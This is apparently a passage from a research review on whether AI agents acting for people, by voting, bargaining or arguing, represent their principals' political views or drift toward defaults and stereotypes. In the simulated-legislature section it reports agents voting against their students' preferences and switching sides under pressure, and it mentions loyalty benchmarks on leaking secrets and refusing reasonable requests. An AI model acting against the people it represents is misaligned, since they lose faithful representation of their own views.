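When an agent is told little about its user, its answers should drift towards the model's default views. GPT-6 Sol's answers as "a Korean citizen" were almost the same as those it gave with no assigned identity. A strong identity cue should move answers towards the partisan views expected of someone with that identity. The best evidence for this is *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven leading models personas of 70 to 250 words, such as a revolutionary economic leftist or a hardline social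 authoritarian. The personas explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3%.

The first two figures are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to cover the whole political spectrum. The third is more informative because it would have been higher if the model had kept to its default. Bućan and colleagues also mention a study that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. So these models still have a default, but a strong enough persona can override it.

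Asking a model to judge what is in a person's interests is likely to move its answers towards its default view, even when the prompt gives strong cues about the person's identity. In Fulay's study, the Republicans had full biographies that named their party, but their agreement with the default still rose from 19% to 62% when the models judged their interests.

Drift towards the model's own views is hard to distinguish from drift towards the user's expected views when a persona combines positions that rarely go together. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that models playing somebody economically left-wing and socially authoritarian usually gave left-wing economic answers but kept giving libertarian social ones. Those social answers could reflect either the models' default views or a stereotype of the left as socially libertarian.

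A simple model shows why adjusting the strength of the cue would not fix Ruth's agent. Suppose its answer on an issue is

answer = (1 − *s*) × default + *s* × party line

where *s* is the strength of the identity cue, from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), let the default be −0.6 and the party line 0.8 on every issue. Suppose Ruth's own positions are 0.7 on taxes, 0.2 on guns and −0.4 on climate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted such a formula to an agent. To match her, *s* would have to be 0.93 on taxes, 0.57 on guns and 0.14 on climate. An agent tuned to get her taxes right would put her at 0.7 on climate too, among the firm opponents of a limit she supports.

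## Agents that vote and bargain for people

No single setting for party loyalty fits Ruth, so her agent has to learn her views issue by issue. In several recent projects, agents learned from real people in roughly this way, then voted, bargained or argued on their behalf. These projects provide the most direct evidence available, although the tasks were short and hardly any set one party against the other.

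### Ten votes on shareholder proposals

Andrew Hall's 2026 class at Stanford tested AI agents on shareholder votes, in which investors decide questions such as whether a company should report on its emissions. Fulay, Demir and colleagues had already recommended testing agents on these votes in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025). Small investors face hundreds of proposals a year and have little time for them. When the fund manager Vanguard offered its investors a choice of voting policies, 2% accepted the offer.

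The thirty students voted yes or no on ten real proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used to test AI agents. A week later, each student taught an agent how they vote. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on the same ten proposals. Free Systems reports that the agents matched their students 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Two agents got all ten votes right.

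Some agents apparently represented their students better than others, since the two agents with perfect scores were probably not just lucky. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty agents would be about 3%.

But 50% is a weak baseline. If the students voted yes on two thirds of the proposals, an agent that always voted yes would score 67%. A student whose views happened to match Haiku's default stance could also get a perfect agent without teaching it anything. Free Systems gives no score for an agent with no interview, or for one that knew only whether its student was on the left or the right, so we can't tell from the 62% how much the interviews helped. Some of the agents' apparent errors may also be correct votes, because a student who had spent a class examining their principles might no longer agree with the answers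 they gave the week before.

The two students with perfect agents had used different methods. One began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered about twenty questions. She noticed that the agent kept asking about topics her paragraph had already covered, so she told it to ask ten rapid questions that would be hard for her and controversial given what she had already told it. The agent then moved on to gun control and health care.

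The other student answered only a few questions before asking the agent to interview him about his values and challenge his answers. The agent occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he corrected the summaries.

Other students tried to teach their agents general rules. One gave just five long answers, each with a framework, the evidence the agent should look for, and exceptions. His framework for emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but he told the agent not to apply it to investing by environmental and social criteria. Another student had the agent read the newsletters she subscribed to and write her a "constitution" based on them. Free Systems does not report how these agents scored.

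Ruth's agent could easily have the same problem as the first student's. If Ruth starts with taxes and immigration, the agent will probably ask her more about those topics and still have to guess her view on drug prices. Asking for hard questions is a sensible way to find out where she disagrees with her party, but two successes are weak evidence for any method. The students chose their own methods, and those who chose well may also have had clearer views to begin with.

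### Beating the party-line baseline

The Brazilian study in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, written with Grandi and Hidalgo, includes the comparison that the Stanford test lacks. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to make 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. For each person in the second half, the models had only political orientation and demographic details such as age, sex, education and location.

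Llama 2 predicted 77% of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, and Mistral and Falcon 69% each. The researchers compared the models with the bundle rule, which always picks the proposal from the candidate on the volunteer's own side. They split the comparison by the volunteer's side and by whose proposal the volunteer had chosen, which gave 24 comparisons across the six models. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21. For example, when left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule.

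The three exceptions were Mistral, Falcon and Gemma, which did worse than the rule when left-wing volunteers chose one of Bolsonaro's proposals. That is discouraging for Ruth, because she also chooses the other side's proposal when she supports an emissions limit.

The bundle rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate. On those pairs the models were right 65% to 77% of the time, so they were using information beyond the label.

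The models had seen no choices by the people they were predicting, though, so they could have learned only what people of a similar age and education tend to want, or which proposals nearly everybody likes. A rule that always picked the more popular proposal might also predict choices better than the party line does, but the study does not test one. An agent could pass this test by predicting what left-wing graduates in Rio usually prefer, and still miss where a particular graduate differs from them.

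The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of each person's own choices. This improved its estimate of the whole group's preferences more than demographic details alone did, but the result doesn't show how much the choices help with any one person.

All six models predicted left-wing volunteers more accurately than conservatives or centrists, even after training on equal numbers of each. Some also changed more than 30% of their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. These are old models, and newer ones may well be more consistent. The bundle rule is simple to compute, and it would have made the Stanford result much easier to interpret.

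### When the principal is an organisation

An organisation that has written down its principles may be easier to represent than a person. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall gave Claude Sonnet 4 the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. On 35 real shareholder proposals, the model agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time.

That is far better than the 62% in the Stanford class, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" over "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the level of agreement. Hall seems to have tuned the wording on the same 35 proposals he used to test it, so the agent might do worse on new ones. Some of ISS's recommendations may also have been in the model's training data.

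A political party is harder to represent because its members disagree. For the Swiss part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero, Yang and Helbing built an agent for each of 138 lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The agents discussed twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent had to keep to its lawmaker's recorded vote.

For each party, another model acted as mediator. It drafted four statements of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and the agents judged how well each one represented them. The mediator used their comments on the best draft to write the next four, and continued for five rounds.

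The researchers grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted. A statement covered a faction if that faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Coverage is the share of factions covered, so a statement that covers two of four factions scores 0.5, whatever their sizes. The researchers had the same agents rate the party's own press release and compared the two scores.

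The table's first two result columns count the proposals on which the mediator's statements clearly covered more factions than the press release did. The second of these uses ratings based on the lawmakers' speeches about the proposals. The last column gives the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases.

| Party | Ratings from past records | Ratings from speeches | Correlation between ratings |
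|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not given |

The mediator's statements usually covered more of a party's internal views than the press office's did, but the comparison favoured the mediator. It revised its drafts to satisfy the agents that judged them, and no lawmakers rated the statements. A press office writes for voters and has good reason to make the party look united.

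The correlations also cast doubt on some of the results. The Centre has one of the best scores in the table, but its agents' ratings correlated only weakly with ratings based on what the same lawmakers said about the proposals. The correlation was weakest for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that right-wing speakers more often describe a situation than demand a policy, which makes their position harder to extract. Gaps in the models' training data could also explain the weak correlation.

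For example, the Centre opposed a proposed national climate fund. Its press release said that the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year and that the government already spent about 2 billion on climate and energy. The mediator's statement also opposed the fund, but called climate protection an important goal, added concerns about centralisation and local autonomy, and gave no figures. More of the party's lawmakers might recognise their view in this wider statement, but a voter would learn less about why the party objected.

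### Bargaining takes more than positions

After the voting test, Hall's class put the same agents into a simulated legislature, where the agents voted on the three proposals that had most divided the students. Each agent had 100 tokens of play money to buy other agents' votes, and the software enforced any deal the agents made. Students could read their own agent's reasoning but could not overrule it.

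One agent sold its vote on every proposal. Another sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. The student thought he would have wanted a strategic legislator to do this, though Free Systems says it might have been a fluke. Many agents wasted tokens by paying others to vote the way they were already voting.

One student watched her agent vote against all her preferences without making a deal or giving a clear reason. Chance alone may explain this. If an agent has a 38% chance of getting each vote wrong, it has about a 5% chance of getting all three wrong, so this would happen to one or two agents in a class of thirty.

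Another student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had told it her views but not how strongly she held them, so it had little basis for resisting pressure.

An agent that only votes can manage with a list of positions, but one that bargains also needs to know how much its principal cares about each issue. Suppose another agent offers to help Ruth on one issue if her agent gives way on a different one. The deal is worth

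*w*₁ × *d*₁ − *w*₂ × *d*₂

where *w*₁ is how much she cares about the issue she gains on and *d*₁ is how much the deal improves her chance of getting her way there. *w*₂ and *d*₂ are the importance and the lost chance on the issue she gives up.

Say Ruth, a Republican, supports the emissions limit and opposes the new gun rule, and rates their importance to her at 8 and 2 out of 10. Another agent offers to vote against the gun rule if hers votes against the limit, and each vote changes the chance of the outcome by 0.1. The deal is worth 2 × 0.1 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.6 to Ruth, so her agent should refuse. But if the agent assumes that a Republican cares most about guns and swaps the two ratings, it values the deal at 0.6 and accepts. An agent can therefore caricature Ruth's priorities even when it has her positions right.

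The same sum shows why paying for a vote you already have is a waste, since the payment doesn't change the chance of winning. But the sum doesn't cover limits. Ruth might refuse to trade away her climate vote at any price, or think that selling votes is wrong. The agent has to treat these limits as rules, because if it treats them as very high ratings, a generous enough offer will override them. Free Systems concluded that almost none of its agents had been built with information about their students' priorities, acceptable trades or limits.

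### When agents argue on someone's behalf

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide money between four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. An agent interviewed each person and then argued for them in a discussion with agents that represented invented people, while another model drafted the group's budget. Each person also joined such a discussion directly and, separately, was interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget alone.

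Most people preferred to speak for themselves, rating that option 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and said nothing they wouldn't have said. But one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled", and another felt they had no agency in the discussion.

This is encouraging, and it comes from real people judging their own agents. However, people's own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points over the agent process, so some may have moved towards their agent's position before judging its accuracy. Satisfaction can also be misleading, as Free Systems cites research on negotiating agents in which the people who did worse often failed to notice. The topics were also questions of AI policy rather than the issues that define the parties, which gave the agents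 fewer chances to fall back on a partisan stereotype.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated principals to find out which agents had the most influence. An agent moved the group's budget closer to its principal's when the principal told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also helped, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models. So an agent might understand Ruth perfectly and still have less influence than one with a blunter style or a better model.

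Agents that act without a fresh interview may represent people less distinctly. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents debate on their users' behalf. Each agent keeps a written memory of its user and can join debates on its own. When the researchers analysed the site, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Opinions within the same debate were more alike when the agents wrote them from memory than when the opinions followed an interview about the topic. On a similarity measure where 1 means the same meaning, opinions written from memory averaged 0.745 and those that followed an interview averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions based on longer memories were slightly more alike than those based on shorter ones.

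This looks like dilution in agents that work for real users. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves were just as similar, even though those agents probably ran on a wider range of models, so one model's default stance is unlikely to be the whole cause. But only 33 of the opinions were written after a topic interview, and the users who gave those interviews may have had more distinctive views. The measure also doesn't show whether any users disagreed with what their agent wrote.

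A marketplace experiment found no such convergence. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Perhaps instructions written for a particular task preserve the differences between people, whereas a general memory lets the model's habits have more influence. The topic interviews on Habermolt also suggest this, but no experiment has directly compared task-specific instructions with a general memory.

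Differences between people that survive in their agents aren't necessarily faithful. In the marketplace, gender and personality helped to predict how well people's agents did, even though the agents had no information about either, and some of the patterns reversed those between human negotiators. People also differed in what the paper calls "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue their goals. Ruth's agent could represent her badly just because she isn't very good at writing instructions.

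### Does the work itself change an agent's politics?

A model may show different values when it acts than when it answers questions. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools, and the models' value profiles differed strikingly between the two formats. Each of the full benchmark's 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict, and another model scores the agent's actions against a list of behaviours that psychologists have checked.

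The researchers tested 14 models and found their priorities rather alike. Among five moral values, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 models, and authority or purity ranked last for 10. Conservatives usually give authority and purity more weight than liberals do, so an agent that falls back on these priorities could dilute a conservative principal's values. But the agents in these tasks had no political principal to represent, so nobody knows whether a good persona would override the pattern. If a model's default priorities differ between talking and acting, a questionnaire may give the wrong baseline for detecting dilution in an agent's work.

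Agents also look things up, and a party label can affect which sources they cite. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, had six models answer questions about the 2026 midterm elections, with the same search results available every time. A stored memory that the user was a Republican shifted the models' citations to the right. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media did the same, and also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. If Ruth's agent prepares a submission this way, her party label could affect its choice of evidence before it affects the argument. Some Republicans would prefer those sources, but the label alone doesn't show that Ruth is one of them.

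In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models with web search to recommend a party to 36,300 invented voters in Japan's general election. All five steered voters with left-leaning views towards the Communist Party, even though other parties on the left were available. According to Stanford FSI, the researchers think the information the models could reach may matter as much as their training. An agent might understand a person's positions and still choose the wrong party for them because that party's material is easier to find.

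Long or tedious work is another possible influence. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* gives the details of the experiment Hall described to Gilson. In 3,680 sessions, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document. In half of the sessions the work was accepted quickly, and in the other half a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong.

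Afterwards, the agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. Their ratings shifted by about 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale, most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference. In a smaller follow-up, notes passed this shift on to later agents, even those whose own work was easy, though the notes rarely mentioned politics.

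The shifts are small, and they concern what the agents said about their own views when they weren't representing anyone. An agent that has redrafted Ruth's submission six times might become slightly less sympathetic to her views on taxes, or using her persona might prevent any such change.

Agents that work together don't always drift left, either. *Physics of Agents* (2026) tracked groups of models that exchanged political opinions over eight rounds. The share of groups that leaned right rose for three of the four models tested. GPT-4o-mini's groups mostly leaned left at the start, but the share leaning right still rose from 30% to 37%. So a model's starting position doesn't reliably predict which way its agents will move.

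In another of Hall's experiments, which Free Systems describes, agents with competing goals met for twelve sessions to divide a limited budget under a constitution they could amend. The constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents eventually spent nearly all their debating time on procedure. An agent this occupied with procedure could fail to represent its principal's politics even if it never adopted a different view.

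### Loyalty without understanding

Benchmarks for an agent's loyalty mostly don't test whether it represents its principal's values accurately. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* checks whether an agent reveals its principal's secrets, gives in to pressure or refuses reasonable requests. In one scenario, it must sell a used car without revealing the lowest price the owner would accept. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) has 1,764 scenarios, such as refund disputes and medical bills, and tests whether the agent keeps confidences and asks for approval when it should. In both, the instructions already state what the principal wants. An agent that represented Ruth as a standard Republican could defend a position she doesn't hold and still do well on these tests, because it would leak nothing and might be very hard to talk out of that position.

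No published study appears to have asked real partisans whether they would endorse a long piece of work, such as a month of consultation replies, that an agent did for someone with the same politics. The Stanford class compared single votes with students' earlier answers. Anthis and colleagues asked people about their own agents after a short discussion, and the Swiss study used agents as the judges. The most direct evidence is therefore of little help in determining whether an agent caricatures its principal over a long task.

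Users may not catch such errors. Habermolt lets them correct anything their agent has written and sends them a weekly email about the recent action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been happy with what their agents wrote, or may never have read it.

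## Ideological Turing tests: whether adherents recognise their own view

If Ruth seldom reads what her agent writes, other Republicans could check it for her. An ideological Turing test works roughly like that. Someone states a view they do not hold, and people who hold it judge whether the writer is one of them. Most results come from people imitating their political opponents. A few studies have asked people or models to grade what models write about politics, but those models were answering single requests, not working as agents for a principal.

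### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a 2011 Econlib post responding to Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Krugman complained that conservatives give bizarre accounts of what liberals want, such as getting everybody to ride trains to make them more open to collectivism.

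Caplan, a libertarian, proposed a test in a chat room. He would join five liberals with doctorates in the social sciences, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan set no pass mark, but offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. A natural pass mark is one vote in six, the rate at which readers guessing at random would pick the impostor.

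Caplan also described the skill as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". This standard differs from passing as an adherent in a chat room, because many real adherents are neither clear nor persuasive.

### Democrats and Republicans both pass

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni ran a much larger version with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols in 2019, which he describes in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words explaining either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", so about half had to lie. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, some real and some fake, from both parties, and earned up to $4 for labelling them correctly.

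Readers did no better than they would have by flipping a coin. Democrats could not tell real Democrats from Republicans posing as Democrats, and Republicans did equally badly with their own side. The researchers measured this with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(share of real statements called real) − *z*(share of fake statements called real)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reader who believes 60% of the real statements and 60% of the fake ones scores 0, while one who believes 70% of the real ones and 50% of the fakes scores about 0.5. Readers from both parties scored close to 0, largely because they believed too many statements of every kind.

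Readers also rated how strongly each writer identified with the party, and the fake statements seemed just as partisan as the real ones. So the impostors did not, on average, exaggerate or understate the partisanship they were imitating. Committed partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and writers could not predict which of their statements would succeed.

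These results seem to conflict with surveys in which people badly misjudge the parties, such as Ahler and Sood's. Mastroianni gives two reasons to be wary of such surveys. People may use them to vent, and a Democrat who attributes monstrous views to Republicans may only mean that he dislikes Republicans. Researchers also tend to choose questions on which they expect to find large misperceptions.

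Both findings could be right, however. Someone who thinks that 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year can still write a believable paragraph about low taxes and secure borders. Survey respondents estimate how common something is in a party, whereas people taking the test have to imitate one plausible member of it. The result counts against the claim that partisans have no idea what the other side believes, but not against the claim that they overestimate how many of its members believe it. A model with an exaggerated picture of Republicans might pass the test for the same reason.

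Pretending may also have been too easy. Mastroianni's readers saw only one paragraph, whereas Caplan's would have had an hour to ask questions. The true and false statements also differed in ways that readers missed. A statistical model trained on the text labelled about 70% of the statements correctly, and adding a language model called BERT improved on that. In other studies Mastroianni mentions, people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, but good at faking views on covid vaccines, Brexit and veganism.

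### Why a caricature can pass

A reader who labels a statement "real" has decided that some Republican could have written it. The party-line agent that opposes every gun rule and every emissions limit would easily meet that standard, because some Republicans hold all those views. Ruth doesn't hold all of them, and she wouldn't sign the letter.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes Turing's test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and more narrowly of whether it can deceive. Passing it therefore doesn't settle whether an agent can state a person's views in a way that person would recognise. Ruth needs the opinions in her submission to be her own, even if the council can tell that her agent typed it.

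Judges who expect a stereotype make the problem worse. The law professor Ilya Somin, a libertarian, tried to write as a liberal soon after Caplan's post, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he blamed this partly on readers knowing his politics in advance and partly on his not having used much aggressive rhetoric. If he was right about the rhetoric, readers would have rated a cruder imitation higher.

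An honest statement can fail the test if judges are wrong about what party members believe. Suppose that half the statements are fake, and that 30% of real Republicans and 30% of impostors say they support an emissions limit. A statement's position on the limit then gives no clue to whether it is real. But suppose judges believe that only 10% of real Republicans support the limit, and are right about the impostors. They will put the chance that a statement is real at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, if it supports the limit, and at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, if it opposes it. These judges would probably take Ruth's own words for a fake and accept the party-line agent's version. Choosing Republican judges may not prevent this, because Ahler and Sood found that people misjudge their own party too.

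The economist Noah Smith raised a different objection on his blog, Noahpinion (2014). He thought an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor could pass by memorising them. As an example, he copied an answer about a principle of Austrian economics from the Mises Institute's website. He did not understand it, but thought it might convince an Austrian economist with a little rewording. A reader replied that the same complaint applies to nearly every exam.

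The reply is fair, but Smith's objection suggests testing agents on questions they haven't seen before, as good examiners do with students. An agent can answer a consultation on income tax with stock phrases. A proposal to let the council charge drivers by the mile is harder, because the agent has to work out whether Ruth would object to it as a tax or welcome it as a way to cut emissions.

Judging statements one at a time also hides a lack of variety. If the agents of a hundred Republicans all send the council the same competent party-line letter, each letter could pass the test, even though the hundred people disagree with each other about a great deal.

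### Asking for endorsement

A better test would ask adherents whether a statement represents them, rather than whether a fellow adherent wrote it. Formal debating has a precedent. In a comment on a follow-up to Caplan's post at Econlib (2011), a reader described debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each speaker had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction.

To apply the ideological Turing test to models, researchers could have Republicans read a mixture of statements written by other Republicans and by models, without telling them which were which. The readers would say whether they would sign each statement, what it overstates and what it leaves out. Complaints about overstatement would indicate caricature. Omitting the readers' main reasons, or making concessions they wouldn't make, would indicate dilution.

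The test needs the real statements for comparison because Republicans don't all agree. If the judges would sign 60% of the statements real Republicans wrote, a model whose statements they would sign 58% of the time has done nearly as well as a real Republican, even though 58% looks poor on its own. Complaints need the same comparison, since judges will also find some real statements overstated.

A score of 85% on the same test would be suspicious, because a model could earn it with statements that almost anybody would agree with, such as that hard-working families deserve a fair deal. The question about omissions should reveal this if judges have the patience to answer it. Researchers should also recruit judges who don't follow politics closely, since the people who follow it most closely tend to have the most distorted picture of the parties and may also be the most likely to volunteer.

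### What Anthropic measures instead

Anthropic has made passing the ideological Turing test an explicit goal for Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines this as "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". This is more demanding than Caplan's chat-room test, and closer to the endorsement test, because each side must support the description as well as recognise it.

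The evaluation in the same post uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. Other tasks include funny stories and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures, so the evaluation does not test whether adherents recognise their own view.

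Even-handedness means helping equally well with requests from opposing sides. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader compares the two responses and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of about one half or more. The other two measures are how often a model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses the request.

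| Model | Even-handed pairs | Acknowledges opposing perspectives | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given | not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and reports that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs now fail, so the measure can no longer show much improvement. The scores also come from single replies to short requests, which are very different from a month of an agent's work.

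### Two equal caricatures

A model could get a perfect even-handedness score while caricaturing everybody. Suppose Ruth, who mildly objects to a new gun rule, and her Democratic neighbour, who mildly supports it, each ask for a persuasive essay about it. In Ruth's essay, the model writes that the rule is the first step towards confiscating every gun in the country. In her neighbour's, it writes that anyone who opposes the rule does not care whether children die. Neither woman would endorse the essay written for her, but both essays have a vivid opening, four statistics and a rousing end, so a grader comparing them would have good reason to choose "similarly helpful".

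This can happen because the score depends on the difference between the two essays, so an error of the same size in both cancels out. For arguments, the grading instructions cover evidence and persuasiveness, including emotional resonance and rhetorical devices, but not whether supporters of the position would recognise it. For explanations and analysis, the grader also considers accuracy, which might catch a false account of what a party believes.

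Watering down both sides' views equally would also go unnoticed, and the score for opposing perspectives could even reward it. The grader rates how much each answer hedges from 1 to 5, where 5 means so much hedging that the reader can hardly find a position. In the published method, an answer counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives if the grader gives a combined probability above 50% to ratings of 4 and 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that this score rose from 59.5% for Opus 4.8 to 75.8% for Opus 5 when both models ran with the standing instructions used on Claude's website.

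Anthropic counts a higher score as better, which makes sense for a chatbot that informs the public. But an agent that hedged as much in Ruth's submission to the council would be arguing against the person it acts for. Her instructions might well prevent this, but the evaluation doesn't test that, because none of its requests involve acting on someone's behalf.

A high score on the evaluation is not evidence that a model passes the ideological Turing test that Anthropic sets as its goal. This limitation is not a flaw in the evaluation as a measure of even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of political bias might produce different results.

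### Who should do the grading

Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that AI companies should not use their own models to grade political bias, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A model that acquired a political leaning in training may not be able to detect it, much as partisans seldom consider themselves biased. Hall also reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He thinks the public would have little reason to trust a company's ratings of its own models even if they were accurate.

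Anthropic's post, published before Hall's, contains a partial reply. Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the answers. When grading even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another on 85%. Models are also cheap enough that a company can use them to grade thousands of answers every time it releases a new model.

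The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs fall into the "similarly helpful" category and two graders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for Claude and GPT-5. With an observed agreement of 92%, that implies a chance agreement of about 82%, so the two models agreed about 10 percentage points more than chance, out of a possible 18. For this reason, Anthropic considers the human figure a better yardstick than kappa. But it does not publish a kappa for the human graders, so it is hard to tell how much better the models did.

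The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude failed such pairs. Claude's grading seems right here, but the difference shows that the result depends partly on the choice of grader.

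Hall's objection stands regardless of the reply. If most models share a leaning, they can agree with one another and still be wrong. Their agreement shows that a measurement is consistent, but only a comparison with people who hold the views can show that it is accurate. As a small warning, when Mastroianni had GPT-4 label 48 statements from his test as real or fake, it labelled even more of them real than people had, including an obviously sarcastic one.

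Model judges may still be good enough for some purposes. In the Princeton study of ChatGPT's election answers, the Algorithms+Elections Project used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so an OpenAI model was grading its own company's product. But the researchers were comparing answers with and without memory. If a judge rates everything half a point too far to the right, the error is the same in both conditions and disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. This doesn't work for tests of even-handedness, because a judge that finds liberal arguments more persuasive will favour the same side in every pair.

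### What 10,007 Americans thought

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer showed Americans pairs of answers from different models, without the models' names, and asked which way each answer leaned politically. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

Both parties' supporters thought that nearly all the models leaned left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) adds that Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. One typical answer, from an Alibaba model, favoured abolishing the death penalty because it denies people a second chance, and did not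 mention victims' families or deterrence.

By late summer, when the researchers had tested newer models, Americans rated Elon Musk's Grok as the most left-leaning. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. These results are compatible because the models had different tasks. Anthropic asked each model to argue for both sides, while Hall's team asked it a question and let it answer as it liked. A model can argue equally well for both sides when asked and still have a left-leaning default stance, and the human judges were rating that default stance.

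That makes the study useful for predicting dilution but not for detecting caricature, because nobody was asked whether an answer represented their own view. Judges from both parties, and independents, also rated answers higher for quality when they seemed unslanted. People who want a neutral adviser may still want a partisan representative, so this preference doesn't mean Ruth would like a neutral submission.

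### Asking people whether an answer represents them

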